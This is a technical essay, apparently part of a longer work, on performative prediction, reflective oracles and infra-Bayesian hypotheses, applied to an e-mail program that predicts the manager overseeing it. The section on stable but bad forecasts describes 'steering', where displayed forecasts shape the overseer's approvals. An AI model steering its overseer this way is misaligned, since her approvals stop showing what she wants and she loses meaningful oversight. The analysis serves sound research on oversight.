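Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues against models that include the agent using them. An agent with an exact model of a world that includes itself could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of what the model predicts, which would make the model wrong.

The contrarian in that argument is the agent, but a person can also be one. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) imagined a predictor who tries to infer which of several options a person will choose. The person wants to prove the prediction wrong, and this matters more to her than getting her best option instead of her worst. She also knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. If it implied that she would choose a certain option,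 she would discover this and choose another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

Scriven's contrarian defeats even predictions that nobody tells her, because she can recompute them. Psychologists already knew that a prediction can fail because the subject hears it, but they could avoid this by keeping it secret. Against the contrarian, secrecy helps only if the predictor has information that she doesn't know about. The e-mail program might have some, since its user has probably forgotten most of her old decisions.

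One objection is that a strict contrarian is predictable, because she always does the opposite of the prediction. Scriven replied that an onlooker who knows the prediction can say only which option she will avoid, which is little help if there are many options. But if a contrarian manager can only approve or reject, ruling out one option leaves the other. A program that displayed "approve" and stored a hidden prediction of "reject" would be right every time, unless she could work out the hidden prediction too.

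In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both finish their calculations. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose each has to simulate the other step by step. If the manager can perform 10^15 operations before she decides, the program needs more than 10^15 to predict her. If the program uses 10^16, she needs more than 10^16 to duplicate its prediction. Either could defeat a given opponent by being able to perform more operations, but they cannot both have this advantage over each other.

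If the program finishes its calculation and the person trying to defy it does not finish hers, she never learns what to contradict, and the prediction comes true. If the program can't finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson concluded that a particular predictor's failure shows only that it had too little computation to predict that person. A superhuman machine's greater computing power therefore helps it predict an unaided person, but not if it displays its forecast, because reading a number takes almost no calculation.

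### Forecasts that stay correct after people see them

In 1954, two papers showed that a public forecast can be correct even though it changes what people do. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate or for the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that both papers found that a correct public forecast exists if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

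The proof for one manager uses the difference r(p) − p, where r(p) is her approval rate when the forecast is p. Since an approval rate lies between 0 and 1, the difference is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1. If r has no jumps, the difference must equal 0 for some p, and that forecast is correct.

Suppose that r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the program displays a 0% chance of approval, she approves 90% of the time, and if it displays 100%, she approves 30% of the time. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. If the program displays 56.25%, she approves 56.25% of the time.

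This result exposes a gap in Scriven's claim that a contrarian could falsify forecasts of how often she will do something as easily as forecasts of a single choice. If the forecast is 70%, for example, she can do it 30% of the time. But that reaction is continuous, and a forecast of 50% comes true because she then does it 50% of the time.

Her reaction can defeat every possible forecast only if it jumps. Suppose the manager approves every draft whose forecast is below 50% and rejects all the others. Then r(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, so it never equals p. An ordinary office rule could also create a jump, for example if drafts with a forecast above 95% skip her review.

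Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people believe the forecast. If the manager trusted the forecast less and it had only half as much effect on her, r(p) would be 0.9 − 0.3p and the fixed point would move from 56% to 69%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

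A program can do better in one respect by randomising its forecasts. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learner can efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests, which compare forecasts with outcomes. The result holds however people react, even if a small change in the forecast changes their reactions sharply. The learner uses a method that stays calibrated against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. It then makes each new forecast with a predictor chosen at random from its earlier rounds. For many sets of tests, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

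Suppose the program picks half the drafts at random and shows the manager with the 50% threshold a forecast of 49% on those and 51% on the rest. She approves all the drafts marked 49% and rejects all those marked 51%. The average forecast and her approval rate are both 50%, so the forecasts will pass any calibration test that treats 49% and 51% almost alike.

Yet the forecasts are useless, because the displayed numbers barely differ, while someone who knew her rule could predict every decision from the display. Perdomo showed that forecasts can pass much stricter tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Good calibration after people have reacted is therefore weak evidence that a program has an accurate hypothesis about them.

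### Refitting after every reaction

A developer who doesn't know r can look for a fixed point by trial. The program displays a forecast on many similar drafts, measures how often the manager approves, and uses that rate as its next forecast. The table shows this procedure for two managers, starting from a forecast of 0.6. For the second manager, values of r below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

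| Number of refits | Forecast if r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | Forecast if r(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.567 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.563 | 0.930 |
| 9 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.562 | 0 |

The forecasts for the first manager settle at her fixed point. The second manager also has a fixed point, at 0.5, but each refit puts the forecast 1.2 times as far from it as the previous one did. From the ninth refit on, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 and is always as wrong as possible.

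Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this procedure for predictive models in general. They call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would fit better the data that result from using it. They proved that refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities have these meanings:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data change with the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the resulting distributions of data differ by at most ε times that distance. (In the data formulas, ε stood for an error rate.) The difference between two distributions is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves.
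- The *strong convexity* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ makes the best fit stand out more clearly.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. For a single forecast with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of r, ignoring its sign. The slope must then be below 1, so the first manager meets the condition with a slope of 0.6 and the second fails it with 1.2. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that refitting can fail to converge whenever ε is γ/β or more. If a manager's reaction has a jump, no finite ε exists, and Perdomo and colleagues use the 50% threshold as an example with no stable model.

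*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) later weakened the condition by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant c times the square of the forecast. If the reaction is linear, refitting then converges exactly when the absolute value of the slope is less than 1 + c. With c = 0.5, the forecasts for the second manager settle at 0.41, but this stable forecast is wrong because she then approves 61% of the drafts.

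Hardt also showed how to correct this error and how to find the fixed point from only two refits, without waiting for convergence. The second manager's first three forecasts were 0.6, 0.38 and 0.644. They changed by −0.22 and then by +0.264, so the slope is 0.264 / −0.22 = −1.2. The intercept is then 0.38 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the fixed point is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. The method requires the reaction to be linear and to stay the same between refits.

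*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers a much wider range of learning methods. It proves that any online algorithm converges to performative stability if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is how much more the algorithm loses than the best single model would have lost on the same data.

### Stable forecasts that are bad forecasts

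Suppose a busy manager goes along with the display and approves 80% of the drafts marked 80%, and likewise for every other percentage. Then r(p) = p, so all the e-mail program's forecasts are correct and refitting never changes the first one. But the approvals contain no information about what the manager thinks of the drafts. Palacio-Vera found something similar in groups of people who do whatever they expect others to do. If they all believe a public forecast, it can be correct even when a correct private forecast is impossible.

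Refitting can also produce a poor forecast when the tendency to follow the display is weaker. If r(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the slope is below 1 and refitting settles at 50%. The average squared error there is 0.25, higher than for any other constant forecast. If the program displayed 100% instead, she would approve 90% of the drafts and the average squared error would be 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which refitting converges to the model with the highest loss. According to Perdomo and colleagues, stable models must be close to the best ones if the data react only weakly, but their bound doesn't help here because a slope of 0.8 is too steep.

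Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's loss when people react to its predictions. *Learning* fits the model to how people behave now, and *steering* changes their behaviour to make it easier to predict. Showing this manager a forecast of 100% is steering. Training would favour it if forecasts were rewarded for matching what she does after seeing them. Her approvals are supposed to be evidence of what she wants, but an approval rate of 90% would mostly reflect the program's influence on her.

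### What old responses are worth

The formula for finite classes assumes that a person's responses are samples from one unchanging source. Suppose the manager decides on about 1,000 drafts a month, and the developer refits the program monthly. If every refit changes her habits, each month's responses come from a different source, and only the latest 1,000 show how she decides now. With 1,000 responses, the formula guarantees the 1% targets for a class of about 220 hypotheses, compared with about 2^7,200 for 40 years of responses from an unchanging manager.

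Old responses can still show how she reacts to different forecasts. The second manager's fixed point could be found from the approval rates that followed displayed forecasts of 60% and 38%, because both rates came from the same reaction function.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting each new model to the last two batches of data, instead of only the latest, can make refitting converge where it otherwise might not. In the paper's setting, the guarantee covers reactions up to about 15% stronger than it does when only the latest batch is used. The second manager's reaction is slightly too strong for the guarantee, but averaging the two batches still works for her. After 0.6 and 0.38, the forecasts are 0.512, 0.565, 0.454 and 0.489, and from the tenth refit on they stay within 0.01 of 0.5.

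All of this depends on her reaction function staying the same. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always leads to the same distribution of data, whenever the developer uses it. But people remember, so after catching the program in a serious mistake, the manager might respond to last year's model differently than she did last year.

An exact hypothesis about complete histories would cover such changes, so a learner with one could use every response she ever gave. But the hypothesis would have to describe how she reacts to any model the developer might introduce. Twelve refits a year give only twelve examples of her reacting to a new model, however many drafts she reads.

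### Forecasts the manager never sees

The program can avoid the search for a fixed point by not showing its forecasts to the overseer. Grunberg and Modigliani called such predictions private. Her approval rate then doesn't depend on the forecast, so the correct forecast is that rate, and refitting finds it in one step if nothing else changes. Cohen's imitator can work this way because it uses its probabilities only to choose between acting and asking.

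A program's actions can still reveal its forecasts. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may take more care. Similarly, the manager may notice that the program passes her only the drafts for which its forecast is uncertain, and may read those more strictly. An exact hypothesis can allow for this, because the history records each time the program passes her a draft. But her answers may not show how she would have treated the same drafts if they had reached her in the ordinary way.

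Secrecy also has a cost. If the manager can't see the forecasts, she can't correct the ones that are wrong about her.

### An overseer who consults the machine

An unaided manager cannot recompute the private forecasts of a program that uses far more computation than her brain, but she could run a copy of the program. Suppose she has a copy evaluate every difficult draft before she decides. Her employer may have good reason to allow this, because a person may be unable to judge a superhuman program's work without help from a system about as capable.

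Suppose predicting the manager's unaided decision takes h operations, and the program has at most B operations for each response. If the copy also uses B operations, a hypothesis that reproduces both the manager and the copy takes h + B, more than the program has. The table sets h at 10^17, enough for 100 seconds of thought at Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second.

| Program's budget per response | Share needed to predict her unaided | Share needed if she consults a copy |
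|---|---|---|
| 10^18 operations | 10% | 110% |
| 10^21 operations | 0.01% | 100.01% |
| 10^24 operations | 0.00001% | 100.00001% |

A bigger program easily has room for a model of the manager when she works unaided, but never when a copy of the program assists her, because enlarging the program also enlarges the copy. The argument about Omega and Bob in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies only to the assisted manager, because her copy is an exact model of the program.

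Lewis and Richardson considered an "unlimited avoider", who always demands more calculation than the predictor can do. They rejected the idea because such a person might have to calculate forever, but they accepted that for any given predictor there could be some avoider it cannot predict. An overseer with a copy of the program doesn't need unlimited powers, because she only has to keep up with that program. Using the copy's advice honestly, without trying to be contrarian, is enough to make an exact hypothesis about her too big for the program.

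The program doesn't always have to repeat the copy's work. If the developer records the copy's advice and adds it to the history before the program predicts her decision, a hypothesis can treat the advice as given, like any other text she has read, and only has to describe how she weighs it. This works if the program can wait until she has consulted the copy, and if she consults no other assistant whose answers go unrecorded.

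Recording the advice doesn't help if the program must make its forecast before she asks the copy what she is about to do. To predict her, the program has to predict the copy's answer, which depends on a prediction of her, and so on without end. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device, are one theoretical solution. A real program would have to stop at some point and give its best estimate. If the copy has the same information and stops at the same point, it gives the same estimate. She then knows the program's private forecast as if it had been shown to her, so the forecast can be correct only if it is a fixed point, meaning a prediction she would still fulfil after learning it.

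The program would regain its advantage if the manager consulted a weaker assistant, such as an older version that used a thousandth of the computation. An exact hypothesis about her would then take h + B/1,000, which would fit easily within a large program. But the older version might also miss the mistakes she needed help finding.

An assisted manager may still be easy to predict approximately. If she follows the copy's advice on 95% of drafts, the program can be right 95% of the time by always predicting that she will follow it. Her approvals would then provide little independent evidence of what she wants, and the remaining 5% might include the dismissals.

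## Hypothesis classes that include reasoners like the learner

A program whose manager consults a copy of it has to predict a reasoner as capable as itself. Game theorists study a similar problem, in which players try to learn each other's strategies. Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with a prior over the opponent's strategy, and always acts optimally given that prior. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the other's strategy, they eventually predict the rest of the game accurately. Their play also approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

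The equilibrium follows because a player who predicts an opponent correctly and plays the best response cannot gain by switching strategies. The condition on the prior is hard to meet because each player's true strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, so a hypothesis class must contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Researchers call the search for a large class with this property the *grain of truth problem*.

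### Why natural classes leave out the opponent

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, described a small class of strategies that contains a learner's best response to opponents from the same class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect in every round. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. For every round t, the class contains the strategy of cooperating until round t or until the opponent defects, and defecting forever after that. It also contains the strategy of cooperating until the opponent defects, however long that takes, and then defecting forever. Once either player has defected, the other will defect forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before then, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and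 the class has a strategy for every possible decision.

This stops being true if we add just one strategy, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected might now do best to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat. No strategy in the enlarged class defects first and later returns to cooperation, so the best response can fall outside the class.

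Adding the missing strategy may not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that this changes the opponent's beliefs, and so may change the opponent's best response to one that the first player's class leaves out. Adding that strategy can change the first player's best response again, and nothing guarantees that the process ends.

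Larger classes often fail to include the learner because learning takes resources. Suppose every strategy in a class depends only on the last three rounds of a game. A Bayesian player learning which one an opponent uses needs evidence from all the earlier rounds, so the player's own strategy needs more memory than any in the class. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two Bayesian agents cannot both meet this condition when each is part of the other's environment.

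Nachbar (1996) found a conflict between predicting an opponent and responding optimally. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players used deterministic strategies, predicted each other perfectly and responded optimally, both would win every round, which is impossible.

Nachbar's result also covers many classes that contain random strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as a list of conditions that no class can meet together in games like this one:

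- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class allows simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every random strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

If both players toss fair coins, each can know the other's probabilities without contradiction, and neither can do better. But a rational player will toss a coin only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers games in which small random changes to the payoffs make such ties almost impossible. For example, if the first player receives 1.01 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, the two moves tie only if the second player,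 who doesn't know about the extra 0.01, shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 49.75%. Without ties, both players choose deterministically and the contradiction returns. Foster and Young concluded that in some situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other from their actions alone, even in principle.

### A device that answers questions about its own users

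If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other's simulation and neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this with an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The programs can toss coins, and each outputs 0 or 1. A question names a program, its input and a threshold p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. A reflective oracle follows these rules:

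- It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if the probability is below p.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The chance of a yes must be the same whenever anyone asks that question.
- If the program might run forever without an output, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1 and answers as if the program always finished.

Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents contradictions. A program can contain its own complete text, so it can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

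| Probability of a yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either, at random | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes | No |

If q is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer no, which would make q zero. If q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, which would make q one. The only consistent solution is that the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2 and the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

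No displayed forecast could be correct for the manager who approved only drafts marked below 50%. But if she asked a reflective oracle whether her probability of approving a draft was above 50%, and then did the opposite of what it answered, her approval rate would be exactly 50%. She would see only a random yes or no, so her approval rate would vary smoothly with the chance of a yes.

A program can also use the oracle to estimate the probability that another program outputs 1. Suppose that probability is 0.3. The oracle answers no when asked whether it is above 0.5, yes for 0.25 and no for 0.375. Ten such questions narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide. The program that asks never has to run the other one, so two programs can predict each other without simulating each other endlessly.

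### How the class comes to contain its own learners

Leike and colleagues chose a reflective oracle and took as their class every environment that a program with access to it can generate. An agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions, including other agents. The class contains every environment that an ordinary program can compute, since a program doesn't have to use the oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that a program with the oracle can also carry out each step of being a Bayesian agent over this class:

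1. **Forecasting.** The agent averages its hypotheses' forecasts by weight. The oracle lets a program estimate each of these forecasts as precisely as it likes, so a program with the oracle can also produce the average.
2. **Valuing actions.** The agent estimates the total reward it can expect after each action, giving less weight to distant rewards.
3. **Choosing.** Suppose two actions have values of 0.7 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. A yes means that the first action is better.

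The oracle is most useful in the last step when two actions have equal values. A program that only refined its estimates might never determine that they were equal. The oracle gives a random answer when the values are equal, which is fine because either action is as good as the other.

The agent is a program with access to the oracle, so any computable world that contains several such agents is also a program with access to the oracle. The agents' hypothesis class therefore includes that world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that such an agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

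The impossibility results do not apply to this class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class violates Nachbar's third condition, because it contains a random strategy that no deterministic strategy in the class can follow in the required way. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can change by any real number, but the class has only as many environments as there are programs. The oracle's treatment of programs that never finish can also make the values of two actions exactly equal.

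### What the theorems guarantee

In matching pennies, two players can each have a grain of truth and still play badly forever. In an example from Leike and colleagues, neither player knows what game they are in. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing strategy if the other didn't change. But under each player's prior, any change would very probably lead to no reward ever again, so neither tries one.

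One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights, acts on it for a while and then picks again. The random choices make the agent explore. Leike and colleagues proved that agents using this method converge to approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment with several agents, even if they don't know the environment in advance.

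Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem fully correctly, and supplied one for players who know the game. In any computable game that repeats forever, Bayesian players whose beliefs about each opponent cover the whole class will almost surely come to play nearly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed.

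Wyeth and colleagues improved the proof of the result on Thompson sampling in unknown games. The result is that, for any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches one. This holds even if the players don't know at the start that other players exist.

Meulemans and colleagues changed the hypotheses so that each one describes a whole universe, including the agent's own actions. An agent's decisions then give it evidence about agents that reason similarly. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the other to make the same choice. Similarly, an e-mail program could use its own judgement of a draft to predict the advice that a copy of itself would give the manager.

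With a reflective oracle, these agents' hypothesis class includes universes that contain the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues proved that after some finite time, with probability as close to one as desired, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about what it will observe. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. For any set of deterministic strategies, there are beliefs under which every agent considers its own strategy the best and never observes anything that contradicts this.

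Meulemans and colleagues also designed a second oracle, which answers questions about a single forecast, the weighted average of all the hypotheses. They call this forecast the *reflective universal inductor*.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this program output 1 with a probability above p? | Does the average forecast give the next bit a probability above p? |
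| Programs that may never finish | The oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | The missing probability stays out of the forecast |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Can look ahead without limit | Looks ahead a limited number of steps |

They proved that this second oracle exists for a wide range of priors, including one that gives more weight to shorter programs. The inductor's forecasts almost surely converge to the truth in every universe in its class.

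### What carries over to an overseer

The construction adds nothing for an unaided manager. If an ordinary program can reproduce the probabilities of her responses, she already belongs to the class of all ordinary programs. The oracle matters if she consults a copy of the program about what she will do. In the theory, she, the copy and the program can all belong to one class, and the program's predictions of her can converge to the truth. A learner can therefore, without contradiction, have an exact hypothesis about someone who can predict it.

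This removes the logical obstacle but not the practical one. In the theory, a question to the oracle counts as a single step, however much computation the answer would take. A real program would have to work out the answer itself, so it still has too little computation to run an exact hypothesis about a manager who consults a copy of the program.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to build one. No program can compute one, but Leike and colleagues found a search that approaches one. At stage k, the search proposes answers to the first k questions in a list of all possible questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It checks the proposal by running the programs those questions are about for k steps, and it revises earlier answers if it reaches a dead end. At stage 20 there are more than 10^120 possible proposals, although the search need not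 try them all.

The proposals eventually settle on a reflective oracle, so the oracle is *limit computable*. This means a program can produce answers that approach the correct one, but nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. A manager who needs a forecast today might get one that the program later reverses. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as "purely theoretical", but think approximations could lead to practical methods.

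The amount of data is a smaller obstacle than the computation, at least for a learner with the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues show that the usual limit on log loss still holds. Adding a copy of the program to a hypothesis about the manager barely raises the limit, because the hypothesis can get the copy's forecasts from the oracle. If describing her takes 10^10 bits and the instructions for consulting the oracle take another 1,000, the limit rises by one part in ten million.

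But that limit does not give a practical learning rate. A real machine would have to use an approximate oracle, whose answers could be wrong for an unknown length of time. The equilibrium theorems show only that good play begins after some finite time or becomes increasingly probable, not how soon this happens.

The construction also makes the class larger, which supports the claim that a practical learner could not learn a class broad enough to include the overseer. Wyeth and colleagues proved that their class contains every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can estimate to any chosen precision, and some whose probabilities no ordinary program can estimate this way. Meulemans and colleagues consider it a drawback to enlarge the class beyond the computable universes, and accept this only so that the class can contain its own learners.

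Wyeth and colleagues also ask whether the theory could describe people. They find it "at least distantly plausible", since people can assume that others have roughly the same computing power as they do, and their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. But they find it hard to justify assuming that everyone uses the same reflective oracle, except perhaps among members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

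A small change to the self-contradicting program shows why the manager and the program must use the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does what the oracle predicts. The oracle would be consistent if it always returned yes, always returned no, or returned yes half the time. If the manager relied on an oracle that always returned yes and the program relied on one that always returned no, the program would be certain of the wrong decision.

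Copies of one program could share an approximate oracle, so the assumption is more plausible for a manager who consults a copy than for one who uses another company's assistant. But the theory also assumes that the oracle's random answers are independent of one another. If the copy used the same random numbers as the program, a contrarian manager could learn the program's random choice from the copy and do the opposite every time.

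## Describing the human only in part

A reflective oracle lets a hypothesis class contain reasoners as capable as the learner, but no machine can have one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still treats the search for a general and natural class of this kind as open. Another approach is to let a hypothesis state something true about the manager and leave the rest open. It could state, for example, that she answers questions about employment contracts correctly at least 80% of the time. This requires no model of her brain or of any copy of the program that she consults.

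### Why the nearest hypothesis is not enough

When the truth is not in the class of hypotheses, a simpler response is to settle for the best hypothesis that is. An *agnostic* guarantee says that the learner does nearly as well as the best member of a chosen class, with no assumption about the world. The bound on log loss is an agnostic guarantee for prediction. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are scarce for acting. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, agnostic learning usually takes an infeasible amount of data.

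Acting is harder than predicting, partly because the program sees only the manager's response to the draft it sent. Kosoy and Pathak note that for such repeated choices, regret relative to the best policy in a class grows with the square root of the number of policies. For a million policies, that factor is 1,000, whereas the log loss bound for a million equally weighted hypotheses is about 20 bits.

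Some guarantees weaken gradually as the nearest hypothesis gets further from the truth. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that these typically require a good approximation in every situation, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Such a guarantee would be of little use for a hypothesis that is right about the manager's routine mail but wrong about dismissals.

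*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy that takes the worse of two actions as long as its observations alternate. The e-mail program could also have this flaw. Suppose it sends a daily summary in either a quick format or a slow one, and the slow one adds 1 more to the program's loss and never helps. Each complaint from the manager adds 10, and her complaints don't depend on the format. The program uses the slow format as long as she complains on every odd day and no even day. Once that pattern breaks, it switches to the quick format for good.

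If she complains at random, with the same probability each day, the pattern soon breaks and the policy wastes at most about 2.2 on average. But if she alternates days on the inbox with a colleague who never complains, the program wastes 1 every day forever. Matolcsi adds that the policy can tolerate some deviation from the pattern, so a little noise in the complaints would not stop the waste.

Choosing the best possible policy for a given prior helps only in some cases. If the program cannot influence the complaints under any hypothesis, and at least one hypothesis gives every sequence of complaints a nonzero probability, the best policy never uses the slow format. This protection can fail if the program can influence the complaints under some hypotheses. In Matolcsi's example, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long reward will follow if the agent keeps taking the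 worse action until a certain date. The promise is false, and a new one replaces it. If the prior favours honest promises and makes such messages very improbable otherwise, the agent keeps complying. Matolcsi concedes that this prior seems contrived.

It is hard to guarantee that a predictor will learn even one regularity when the rest of the data is disordered. Suppose every second draft is an invoice, which the manager always approves, while her other decisions follow no pattern that a program could compute. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that an idealised predictor whose prior favours short programs would learn to expect approval for the invoices. According to Matolcsi, it is an open question whether this result still holds if each invoice is approved only with some fixed probability.

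### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism uses such regularities as its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members and every limit they approach. The set specifies only what all its members have in common. The learner rates each action by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, then chooses the action with the highest rating.

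*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the rule with a bet. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the player, chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

Bob is an ordinary Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance on either question. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. If Bob would answer yes to both, the possibilities are these:

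| True answers | Probability | Question Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +1.1 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | The second | −1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | The first | −1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −1 |

His expected payoff is 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 per round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that leaves open how Omega chooses. The set includes the distribution in the table, so betting yes on both questions is worth at most −0.475 to her. Betting on only one question is no better, because Omega can ask that question whenever she would be wrong and the other whenever she would be right, for an expected payoff of −0.5. Refusing is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

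Bob's mistake comes from his hypothesis class. If it included the possibility that he loses three bets in four, for whatever reason, Bayes' rule would soon lead him to stop betting. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to think of Omega's method in advance. Her refusal depends on Omega predicting her. If she could choose her answers with a coin whose result Omega couldn't foresee, betting would be worth 0.05 again.

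### A partial hypothesis about the manager

Suppose the e-mail program must settle a question about an employee's contract. Acting on the right answer is worth 1, acting on the wrong one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The hypothesis states only that the manager answers any such question correctly with a probability of at least 80%. In the worst case the probability is exactly 80%, so asking her and following her answer is worth at least

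0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The hypothesis does not specify the right answer, so guessing without asking the human could always be wrong and has a worst case of −1. The program therefore asks her.

The statement remains true if she tires, reacts to a displayed forecast or consults a copy of the program, as long as her chance of being right about a contract never falls below 80%. Appel and Kosoy give a similar example of a robot that works among people. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but only a set of distributions can describe the people, whose behaviour may depend on earlier encounters with the robot in ways that are hard to predict.

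A learner can consider many such statements at once. The class running from "at least 0%" to "at least 100%" in steps of 1% has 101 members, so picking one out takes fewer than 7 bits. Several can be true together. If she is never below 80%, "at least 50%" is also true, but its worst case is worth nothing. Appel and Kosoy define regret so that a successful learner must do about as well as the worst case under the most favourable true statement, which here is 0.6 per question. If she is usually right 95% of the time, the program earns about 0.9 per question by asking her.

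A designer must still assume that at least one statement in the class is true, though this assumption is much weaker than before. Including the hypothesis that anything may happen ensures that the assumption holds, but that hypothesis provides no guarantees. The designer therefore needs to find statements that are both true and useful.

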